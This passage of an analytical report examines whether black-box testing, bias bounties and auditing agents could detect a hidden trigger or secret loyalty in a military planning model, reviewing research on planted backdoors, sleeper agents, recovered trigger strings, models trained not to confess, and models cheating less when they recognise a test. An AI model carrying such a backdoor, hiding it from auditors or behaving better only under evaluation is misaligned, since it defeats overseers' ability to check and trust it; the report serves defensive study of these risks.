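A saboteur can therefore defeat six-way coverage by adding conditions. NIST's finding is a poor guide here because it describes accidental mistakes that someone later noticed. A mistake that needed ten conditions at once would hardly ever cause a failure, so it would seldom enter the records, but a saboteur has good reason to choose such a trigger. However, the saboteur has to make all the conditions hold when the trigger is needed, so a trigger with too many conditions for testing to find may also be one the saboteur can rarely use.

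*Fuzz testing*, which feeds a program random or malformed inputs, suits faults like the one in NGINX, which a few bytes can trigger. A program crash is easy to detect automatically, and many fuzzing tools also record which parts of the code each input reaches and build on inputs that reach new parts. Neither advantage carries over well to the planning assistant, because a late plan doesn't crash anything and a model has no separate branch of code for the official's name.

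Random wording is also a very slow way to find a particular phrase. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible phrases. At 1,000 requests a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years.

In *differential testing*, testers only compare the outputs of similar systems, so they don't need to know the right answer. This is an advantage for testing movement plans. The department could ask all three models on GenAI.mil for the same plan and have a program compare the arrival dates. It could also do this with a sample of live requests, which would include names and combinations that test writers had not thought of.

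The method assumes that the systems do not share a fault. Butler and Finelli found no good basis for assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Language models may be even more likely to fail together because their makers train them on much of the same public text. If press coverage of one delayed deployment gave the assistant its quirk, other models might have learned the same association. A backdoor inserted by one supplier's employee would be less likely to appear in a competitor's model, so a comparison could reveal it. The request would still have to contain the trigger, and the comparison would also turn up many harmless differences between sound plans.

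### Triggers that fit on a list

Testers have a good chance of finding a rare trigger when they can guess what kind to look for. To check whether the assistant behaves differently in a certain year, for example, they can set the date to each of the next 50 years and send ten requests for each, or 500 in all. Ten requests will usually reveal a trigger even if it works only three times in ten. The same approach works for other short lists, such as military ranks, languages, commands or countries.

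Testing every combination of two lists is still manageable. Combining 50 years with 200 officials gives 10,000 pairs, and ten requests for each pair makes 100,000 requests. Adding a list of 500 places raises the total to 50 million. Automated tests could perhaps still run that many, but they would need a way to recognize a bad plan reliably and with little effort.

Testing every item on a list is therefore one of the best uses of a test budget. It would catch many accidental quirks and any saboteur who chose an obvious trigger. But a clean result rules out only what was on the list, and only if the tests present it in a form the model recognizes. Changing the computer's date has no effect if the model gets the date from the text of a request. A secret loyalty may not have a fixed trigger that testers could list.

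### Extrapolating from near misses

Other methods try to estimate the chance of a failure that testers haven't seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic noted that a model may answer the same request safely almost every time but occasionally answer it harmfully. For each test request, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, which can be well above zero even if no harmful answer has appeared.

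They then looked at the requests with the highest probabilities. The worst request in a sample tends to get worse as the sample grows, and the team found that this follows a fairly regular pattern. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten worst requests in a small sample and extended it to predict the worst request in a much larger one.

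Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The misuse tests covered attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Other tests used multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test sample, and the researchers assumed that test requests and later requests come from the same source.

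This kind of forecast depends on near misses. If requests that resembled the assistant's trigger sometimes produced a late plan, the line would rise and testers would expect worse to come. An accidental quirk might well behave that way. For example, naming the official's deputy might also cause an occasional delay. But half of the assistant's trigger has no effect on its own, so testers would have nothing to extrapolate from and might forecast a very low risk with great confidence.

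In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare harmful answers to a given request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the request would have required. They altered a model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration by weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

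Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. One small Llama model from Meta gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the team took only its most likely answer. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The method requires access to the model's internals. A tester who already had the assistant's triggering request could use the method to find out how often a late plan followed, but not to find that request.

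In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured rare behavior without access to the models' internals. They used a second model to define a large population of artificial prompts, which they searched in stages. Each stage starts from the prompts that produced the most extreme behavior so far and looks for others that produce behavior at least as extreme. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, six stages reach behavior that only one prompt in a million produces. They measured excessively long or repetitive answers in 12 models, with as few as 200 evaluations.

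Length works well here because an answer can grow gradually, and testers can use each stage to decide where to look next. The planning assistant gives them no such stages to follow. The probabilities also apply to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often a behavior will occur in actual use.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

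Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some settings, even better testing methods cannot find every trigger if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Their results are about *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. A supplier who trains such a model can keep a secret key, and anyone with the key can flip the model's decision by slightly changing an input.

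The theorem for black-box testing applies to any classifier. It assumes that digital signatures, which protect much internet traffic, are secure against forgery. Under that assumption, a malicious supplier can produce a version with a backdoor such that no efficient method can find even one input on which it differs from the original, unless the tester has the key. A method is efficient here if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Even differential testing would fail, though the tester could query both the backdoored version and a clean copy as often as an efficient method allows.

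Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger theorem about white-box testers, who can see a model's complete description and its training data. For certain simple training methods, even these testers cannot efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. The methods use randomly chosen features or a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain other mathematical problems are hard to solve, some of them related to codes meant to resist quantum computers. The theorem doesn't cover the way companies train large language models, so it leaves open whether white-box testing of those models can succeed.

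The theorems also don't show that every backdoor is this well hidden. The black-box theorem assumes a supplier who can alter the finished model. The stronger theorem holds even if the supplier must use a prescribed training method and data and can tamper only with the random choices made in training. Someone who could only slip documents into the training data could neither alter the finished model nor tamper with those random choices, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their strict white-box standard. For the planning assistant, the theorems are mainly a reason not to treat a clean black-box test as proof that a supplier is honest.

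Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. One is to verify that the supplier carried out the training correctly, including its random choices. This could work if the customer designs the training and rents only computing power, but the department also relies on its suppliers to design the models. Another is for the customer to train the finished model a little further to try to damage the backdoor. They showed that a supplier can build backdoors that survive this further training.

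A third defense is to add random noise to each input, which can disrupt the slight changes that activate the backdoor. The customer has to know roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is probably to reword each request automatically. That might disable a trigger that depends on an exact phrase. It would not protect the planning assistant, because any faithful rewording would still name the official and ask for a plan to move troops.

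## What the bias bounties and crowdsourced red-teaming found

CDAO has also invited people outside the test offices to test language models in their own ways through its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) program. The public record shows two exercises, a bias bounty in early 2024 and a test of medical chatbots later that year. In both, participants typed requests into a language model and reported answers that seemed biased or unsafe. Neither exercise was designed to find hidden triggers, but a varied group of participants might still find one by accident.

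### The first bias bounty

CDAO's Responsible AI Division opened the contest on January 29, 2024. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) gives February 27 as the closing date, but *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) gives the contest's length as a month and a half. The software firm ConductorAI ran the contest with Bugcrowd, whose platform lets organizations pay outsiders to find security flaws. MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), a reprint of the announcement, also lists BiasBounty.AI as a partner in CDAO's two planned exercises.

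Anyone in the United States could enter, and entrants did not need to know how to code. They had black-box access to an open-source language model through a chat window. The contest rewarded entrants only for finding what the rules called "protected class bias", meaning answers that favored or disadvantaged people because of a characteristic that federal law protects, such as age, race or sex.

The best public account is *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, security researcher Keith Hoodlet, who writes as securingdev. Participants made up plausible military tasks, gave them to the model and pressed a button to report a biased answer. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a final round. The $24,000 prize pool was split into $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000 for the top three and $250 for each of the other 32 qualifiers.

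Hoodlet submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. When asked which companies' proposals should go forward, it regularly chose companies led by men with traditionally English names. It also favored young men for an imaginary medical research project, although its instructions were to choose a diverse group.

Hoodlet kept most of a request the same and changed one thing at a time. In some recordings, the model chose the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. This repetition shows that the model was consistent, but an unbiased model would also repeat itself if its randomness were turned off. A choice that changes when only a person's sex or age changes is stronger evidence of bias.

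The companies' reviewers had trouble deciding what counted as bias. They rejected some answers because the model had used words such as "might" or "likely", even when it described women as likely to be caretakers at home. They rejected others after consulting the client, without giving Hoodlet a reason. Hoodlet found this infuriating but pointed out that no one had run such a contest for the department before, so the reviewers had no established way to classify findings. Bugcrowd later said its work for CDAO included a scheme for ranking these flaws by severity and a method for detecting them.

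One rejected report is especially relevant to conditional behavior. Hoodlet asked what policies the department would need to change if the law on abortion access changed. The model started to refuse and then repeated the word "rules" several times. The reviewers marked the report "Not Applicable" because the answer was not biased. The response was probably a harmless malfunction, but it was also a strange reaction to a particular topic, and the contest had no category for that.

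The department has not published a report on the contest, so the total numbers of entrants and valid findings are unknown. The target was a freely available chatbot that the department was not known to be using, so the findings are better evidence about this way of testing than about any model the military uses.

### Whether the second bounty took place

CDAO said in January 2024 that a second bias bounty would "soon follow". There is no public evidence that it did. Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found nothing about a second one from the department.

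In its next announcement about the program, in January 2025, the department mentioned only one earlier exercise with a financial bounty and dated it to spring 2024. It probably meant the first contest and gave an imprecise date. The medical exercise may have replaced the second bounty, but the department didn't describe it that way or mention any prizes.

### The military medicine pilot

The medical exercise took place in fall 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit that had also organized its own bias bounties, ran it for CDAO with the Defense Health Agency and the program office for military health care systems. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health care analysts. They compared how three popular language models summarized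 clinical notes and gave medical advice as chatbots. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, a reprint of the department's announcement, reports more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

The organizers told the volunteer participants to imitate real situations but use fictional cases instead of patients' records. A department spokesperson confirmed that some findings involved demographic bias but gave few other details, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). The spokesperson also declined to name the three models, saying the organizers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias.

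Hiding the models' names during the exercise was good practice because it kept participants from judging a model by its reputation. But the names are still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the department went on to use any of these models or whether the suppliers have fixed the problems.

The department promised that the pilot would produce *benchmark datasets*, which are standard questions for comparing future models, and a playbook for offices that wanted to run similar exercises. Neither has appeared publicly, nor has a full report. The department might have good reason to keep the datasets private, as testers do with independent test data, but it could still publish the kinds of failure it found and how often each occurred. Shared benchmarks would be valuable because, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, proper benchmarking studies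 are rare in national security.

A civilian exercise shows that more openness is possible. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* released both its prompts and its judgments of the answers, so other researchers can try the same prompts on newer models or disagree with the judgments.

No later CAIRT exercise is on the public record. In May 2026, CDAO's *AI Assurance* web page had only the words "Coming Soon" under its title. That month the office's chief told a House subcommittee that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 AI agents (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The testimony did not mention bias bounties or crowdsourced red-teaming.

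CAIRT appears to have lapsed as a public program, though the department may still do similar work in private. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, a biography of the Responsible AI chief, credits the chief's division with leading "Frontier AI Red Teaming" for the department but gives no details. In November 2026, department spokespersons did not give Vincent an updated account of how the renamed office is organized.

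### What 800 findings can and cannot show

One clear, repeatable finding proves that a model can fail in a certain way. A large collection of findings can also reveal kinds of failure that the department's own testers had not considered, and testers can reuse the requests that caused those failures in later tests. These benefits don't require a random sample or a published failure rate.

The department has not said how many requests participants in the medical pilot sent, so the 800 findings cannot be converted into a failure rate. The rate would be one finding per ten requests if they sent 8,000, but one per hundred if they sent 80,000. Because participants were trying to make the models fail, even the correct rate would not show how often a doctor would meet these problems in ordinary work.

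The total also doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, could give some idea of this if the department published how often each kind appeared. For example, if 80 of the 800 findings were of kinds reported only once, there would be about a 10 percent chance that the next finding would be of a new kind. But like the bound on failure rates, the estimate applies only under similar conditions, which here means similar people doing similar tasks.

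If 200 staff officers test the planning assistant with 50 ordinary requests each, they send 10,000 requests in total. If the trigger arises in one request per 10,000, they will meet it once on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will. If it arises in one request per million, there is only about a 1 percent chance that anyone will meet it.

A much bigger crowd would improve the odds of finding a rare trigger, but they would still be low. In the Generative Red Team Challenge, a public contest, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with language models, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. If all those messages were ordinary requests to the planning assistant, the chance that at least one contained a trigger that appears in one of every million requests would be about 15 percent.

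These figures assume that the officers send the requests they would send at work. The medical pilot allowed only fictional cases. That rule was sensible for patients' records, but in a test of movement planning it would keep the official's name out of every request.

Even an officer who met the trigger and noticed the lost day would have had little reason to report it to the bias bounty. Under the bounty's rules, the report would have earned no money, because a person's office is not a protected characteristic.

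### Contests to find planted triggers

Some researchers have put triggers into language models and challenged others to find them. These contests test more directly whether people can find a backdoor, because the organizers know what the triggers are.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, teams had to find the hidden triggers for backdoors, also called trojans, in models from Pythia, a family of open language models. They received the models and the harmful texts that the triggers would produce. The organizers measured how closely the submitted phrases resembled the planted triggers, a score called recall, and how often the submitted phrases made the model produce the harmful text.

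The teams knew exactly what text the triggers were supposed to produce, but they were much better at finding phrases that produced it than at finding the phrases the organizers had planted. The best recall was about 0.17, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). Random guesses scored 0.14 because short phrases can share fragments by chance.

Many of the phrases that worked were *unintended triggers*, which produced the harmful text although nobody had planted them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) lists telling them apart from planted triggers as one of the main unsolved problems. The government's TrojAI program, which ran repeated rounds of backdoor detection, ran into a similar problem. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers "natural trojans" in large language models as a separate topic.

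If testers find an odd phrase that makes the planning assistant write late plans, they can't conclude that someone sabotaged the model. If the supplier then trains the model to ignore that phrase, a planted trigger may still be there, and everyone may wrongly think it is gone.

Teams came closer to the planted triggers in a 2024 contest that Rando, Croce and colleagues organized and described in *Competition Report* (2024). The organizers trained five copies of a Llama 2 model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string, different for each copy, appeared at the end. Teams competed for $7,000 in prizes to find, for each copy, the string that made its answers as harmful as possible. They had the models' weights and a second model that scored how harmful an answer was.

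Twelve teams made valid submissions to the contest, in which a lower score meant more harmful answers. The five planted triggers together scored −37.7, and the models scored 12.0 with no trigger. The winning team reached −33.4, while the bottom two teams scored about the same as using no trigger. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark.

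The two best teams relied on comparing the five models. A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers for each one. All five models came from the same original model, so most of these numbers were similar across them. Training a model with a trigger had changed the numbers for the trigger's tokens much more than usual. The winning team, TML, looked for tokens whose numbers in one model differed greatly from those in each of the other four.

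For four of the models, this reduced about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. With 50 tokens to choose from instead of 32,000, the number of possible five-token strings falls from about 3 × 10²² to about 300 million. TML then changed one token at a time and kept each change that made the answers more harmful. This step works only if a partly correct string has some effect, and half of the planning assistant's trigger has no effect.

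Mitka's near miss also depended on human judgment. The comparison produced only four strong candidates for that model: "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. The organizers had helped by announcing, a month before the deadline, that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

For one model, TML used a different method and found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. Participants in the 2023 challenge had also found strings that worked but were not the planted ones.

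The teams had several advantages that the department's testers would lack. They knew that every model had a trigger, what it did and where it went in a request. They also knew that it worked on any question, so they didn't have to find the right topic. The organizers had made the backdoors strong by altering a quarter of the training examples. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that testers are unlikely to have several closely related models in practice, as the teams did, and call for methods that don't depend on them.

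Teams in the contest also knew that a trigger existed, so a team that found nothing knew it had missed something and should keep looking. Testers who find nothing in the planning assistant can't tell whether they missed a trigger or there is none, and at some point they will have to stop.

### What crowds are good for

The best argument for crowds is that different people know different things. At the civilian medical event, the organizers put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. The clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, and the technical participants knew how to word requests to test a model's limits. In a test of the planning assistant, someone who has moved brigades by rail would be much more likely than a general software tester to notice a lost day. Someone who works with the official might also use the official's name without being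 asked to.

Testers from outside a supplier are also useful because they don't share its assumptions or its interest in a good result. UNESCO's (2025) guide to running red-teaming events is for communities without technical training as well as specialists. But Kucenko and colleagues found that the winners of public bias bounties mostly had technical or quantitative backgrounds, so opening a contest to everyone may bring in less variety than its organizers hope for.

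Crowdsourced testing can also be cheap. CDAO's first bounty offered $24,000 in prizes, compared with contracts worth up to $200 million for each supplier. However, someone also has to check the reports. Judges in the Generative Red Team Challenge had 6,384 submissions to review and accepted 2,702. Automated auditing agents can send many more requests than volunteers, but they add to the reviewing work unless they can also judge the answers reliably.

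Kucenko and colleagues describe a method by Globus-Harris and colleagues that makes the checking easier. Each participant describes a group of cases that a model handles badly and submits a better model for that group. A program then tests the claim on data the participant has not seen and, if the claim holds, combines the two models. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who used both their own analysis and automated searches did better than those who relied on algorithms alone.

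In principle, the group could be "requests that name this official and concern moving troops". But if the available data contain no such requests, a participant can't discover the problem and the program can't confirm it.

Prize rules can also discourage people from looking for rare faults. Twitter ran the first known bias bounty in 2021 and gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harm from automated systems, objected that this would deter participants from looking for harms to small groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues similarly suggest basing payments partly on the size of the affected group. Both approaches are reasonable for finding common faults, but a fault that made a plan late for one official would earn almost nothing under either. A contest meant to find conditional behavior would have to base payments on severity,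 however rarely the behavior occurs, and accept reports of any suspicious change in a model's answers.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) argues more broadly that the purpose of red-teaming is often vague, and that treating it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". That criticism would be unfair to CDAO's bias bounty, which had a narrow purpose and found the kind of fault it was meant to find, but it would apply if an official cited the bounty or the medical pilot as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

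The department could test how well a crowd detects such behavior by borrowing from the trigger-finding contests. It could plant ten triggers, some more common than others, in a copy of the planning assistant, give the copy to 200 staff officers, and count how many triggers they found without hints. If they found only the two most common, their finding nothing in the real assistant would be weak evidence that it had no rarer triggers. Even if they found all ten, they could still miss a trigger that a saboteur had made harder to find.

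## Experiments that test models from the outside

Researchers have run laboratory versions of this exercise, usually with programs in place of the staff officers. They give a model a hidden behavior and then try to detect it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other animals. Because the researchers know what they hid, they can measure how often each method finds it. Many of these experiments use only black-box testing.

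### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in a request was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove this backdoor.

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all the usual methods, including adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad answers and then train the model not to give them. In some cases, this training taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely. The models then looked safe in tests but still had their backdoors.

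Testers working through a list of years would probably have caught this trigger, but repairs are a more lasting problem. If a supplier trains the planning assistant to ignore a phrase that produced late plans, the assistant will pass the test it failed before, though it may only have learned to respond to a narrower trigger.

Later research at Anthropic found that simple measurements of a model's activations could detect backdoors like these, but this method requires access to the model's internals. Researchers have also moved on from fixed triggers to triggers that depend on the meaning of a conversation, which are harder to list.

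### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a model's secret loyalty to one unnamed politician. They used Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

The loyalty appeared only when a user both expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, a two-part trigger like the planning assistant's. The model then encouraged the user toward actions such as violence or sabotage. When a moderate supporter asked how to help the same politician, the model suggested lawful activities such as joining an advocacy group. It refused to help extreme supporters of other politicians.

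In 200 test conversations that met the full condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. It did so in at most 1 in 40 conversations about the same politician without the extreme intent, and in at most 1 in 100 about other politicians. In ordinary conversations, the models' word-by-word probabilities were almost the same as before the training, so a general test of quality would have shown little difference.

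Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty with prepared prompts:

- asking the model directly about it
- writing the first words of the model's answer, so that it had to continue a confession
- doing the same in what looked like a private space for the model's reasoning
- having the model continue plain text, outside the usual chat format
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

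They repeated these audits at five levels of knowledge. For each combination of model, method and level, they used ten prompts three times each, for 30 answers. An admission counted only if it named the politician, the kind of user and the harmful encouragement. The percentages below are for the small, medium and large models, in that order.

| What the auditors knew | Detected by direct questioning | Detected across all five methods |
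|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also the condition, but not the politician | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The politician, but not the condition | 10%, 17%, 10% | 5%, 3%, 6% |
| Both the politician and the condition | 7%, 13%, 33% | 5%, 13%, 17% |

Knowing the politician's name helped the auditors, but knowing the condition without the name did not. Even with the name, direct questioning worked only three to five times in 30. The two methods that write part of the model's response for it found nothing on these three models until the auditors knew everything.

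The samples are small. By the 3/*n* rule, no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate as high as about 10 percent, and none in 150 with a rate as high as about 2 percent. The differences between the three models at the fourth level could easily be due to chance. But the general result agrees with an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which auditors looked for a different kind of hidden objective. In that exercise, too, according to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

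The strict rule for counting admissions may have excluded some useful leads, since a vague remark about serving someone in secret would be worth following up in a real investigation. But models often invent hidden objectives when an auditor presses them. An automated judge flagged 106 answers as detections across all the models in the study, and human review showed that 35 of them were false. After this review, the three original Qwen models, which had no loyalty training, had no detections at any level.

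A less selective version of the medium model makes the results more worrying. It encouraged extreme actions on behalf of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations and responded to extreme requests *against* its own politician 39 percent of the time. Despite this much stray misbehavior, auditors using the prepared prompts found nothing until they knew the politician's name. The prompts were questions about the loyalty and did not recreate situations in which it would show. Asking the planning assistant whether it ever delays anyone's troops would have the same weakness, and if the late plans came from an accidental quirk, there might be no hidden goal for the question to uncover.

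For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained a model with a simple backdoor, which made it produce a set phrase when given a fixed sentence. Early in training, the model also produced the phrase for as many as 21 percent of inputs that lacked the trigger. Further training reduced this to 1 percent. Testers may therefore find a careless saboteur's backdoor by chance, but a saboteur who checks for this can remove most of the evidence.

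### Automated audits and false alarms

Prepared prompts are a crude test because they don't change in response to what the model writes. An *auditing agent* is a language model that investigates another model. It invents a situation, plays the user, reads each answer and decides what to write next. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an agent that researchers at Anthropic released in 2025, to run 20 audits of each model at each level of knowledge. Separate automated judges scored the conversations for signs of trouble.

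At the first three levels, people who read the conversations found no sign of the loyalty. The judges gave the medium and large models scores close to those of the original models, even when the agent knew the politician's name but not the condition.

The behavior appeared once the agent knew both. People who read the conversations found it in 40 percent of audits of the small loyalty-trained model, 50 percent for the medium one and 40 percent for the large one. But the original small model, which had no loyalty training, gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of its audits, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would have flagged the wrong model. Its safety training was probably too weak to resist a determined extremist, whichever side the extremist supported.

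Comparisons with other politicians helped separate loyalty from general bad behavior. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audits of the medium model with four other names in place of the real one. With the prepared prompts, the auditors detected an apparent loyalty in 18 percent of answers for the real politician and in 4 to 8 percent for the others. This comparison doesn't require a clean copy of the model, but it worked only when the auditors were also given the condition. When Petri was given a name but not the condition, the real politician did not stand out.

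In principle, auditors could try every plausible name with every plausible condition. With 200 names, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, they would need 200,000 conversations, each with several turns. Lamerton and Roger consider searching even a moderately broad list too expensive. That may change as models become cheaper to run.

The study is limited to one kind of loyalty, which extra training added to three finished models, all small compared with those on GenAI.mil. The resulting behavior was blatant, since anyone can see that a model should not encourage sabotage. A loyalty that delayed the official's troops by a day would be harder for an auditor to recognize. However, a supplier could test more thoroughly than the study did, running many thousands of conversations instead of 20 and using a stronger auditing agent. The loyalty also appeared less often under Petri than in the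 original test conversations, so part of the difficulty of detecting it may be that the behavior was narrower than intended.

In three further versions of the medium model, the examples that taught the loyalty made up a smaller share of the training data. These versions still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 percent of suitable conversations. Auditors who knew the politician's name detected it in at most 1 answer in 30, whichever method they used. Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models, although its precision fell as the share of harmful examples shrank.

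### How much better auditing agents can do

A much larger experiment had more encouraging results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit their hidden behavior when asked, because many had readily done so.

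An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best addition, which raised the rate to 58 percent, was a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53 and 52 percent.

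These rates are far higher than Lamerton and Roger's, mainly because many of the behaviors showed up in normal use. A few answers are enough to reveal a model that flatters everyone, for example. The basic agent identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but undue deference to users in only 17. When the agent could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, it found the deference in 41 investigations but the concern for animals in only 37. Each tool was good at finding some behaviors and poor at finding others, so a test team would do well to use several.

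The improvement also depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The best tool succeeded 87 percent of the time when they trained the target on documents describing the behavior and used a simpler method to teach it not to confess. Most of the benefit of the better tools disappeared when they trained it on examples of the behavior and used a stronger method to prevent confession. An agent that does well against the easier models could therefore give a test office false confidence that it would catch a careful saboteur.

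Like the teams in the trigger-finding contests, the agent was told that every model contained something to find. An auditing agent told to make ten guesses about a clean model would still make ten, and people would have to investigate them. The department could measure this problem by mixing clean models with altered ones and counting the false positives.

### When the test itself is the trigger

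Lamerton and Roger's instructions to the auditing agent said that the condition also included evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher probing the model. An auditor who has the right politician and the right kind of user can therefore still miss such a loyalty if the model recognizes the test. Ordinary commercial models with no planted loyalty also recognize tests.

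AI models now very often consider that they might be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, also reported more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

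*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

The 96 percent figure measures how often a model raised the possibility of a test, not how often it acted differently as a result. A model might write that a request looks artificial and then answer it as it would a real one, or it might behave differently without mentioning tests. A test is misleading only if the model behaves differently in it than in real use, and a model that is equally suspicious in both might behave the same way in both.

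A drop in how often models voice suspicion of a test can also be hard to interpret. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for an earlier GPT-5.5 version, according to the news site Forkast. These percentages alone don't show whether the newer model suspected tests less often or wrote about its suspicions less often.

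Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 scored transcripts of automated audits according to whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to make this assessment. The card reports that this happened in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how the behavior changed. If the model behaved better in those audits than it would in real use, Anthropic's results are too favorable, and the 43 percent figure doesn't measure by how much.

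### What happens when a model knows

The direct way to measure the effect is to give a model the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempted models to cheat. In one set of runs, the task began with a sentence identifying it as part of a benchmark of AI agents' behavior. That sentence lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent, but lowered the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, only from 57 percent to 53 percent.

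This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice describes it as very tentative. The added sentence had also seemed the most revealing in earlier work, so other wording might have a smaller effect. Still, a tester who used just the version with that sentence would have seen only about a fifth of the cheating.

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models were doing long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for.

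Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that a test was under way made no significant difference, but stating the test's purpose changed the results substantially. A correct statement of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The results therefore depended on what the model believed the testers wanted to measure.

The two findings may be compatible, because the sentence peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behavior. But the experiments used different companies' models and different tasks, so this explanation needs to be tested directly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

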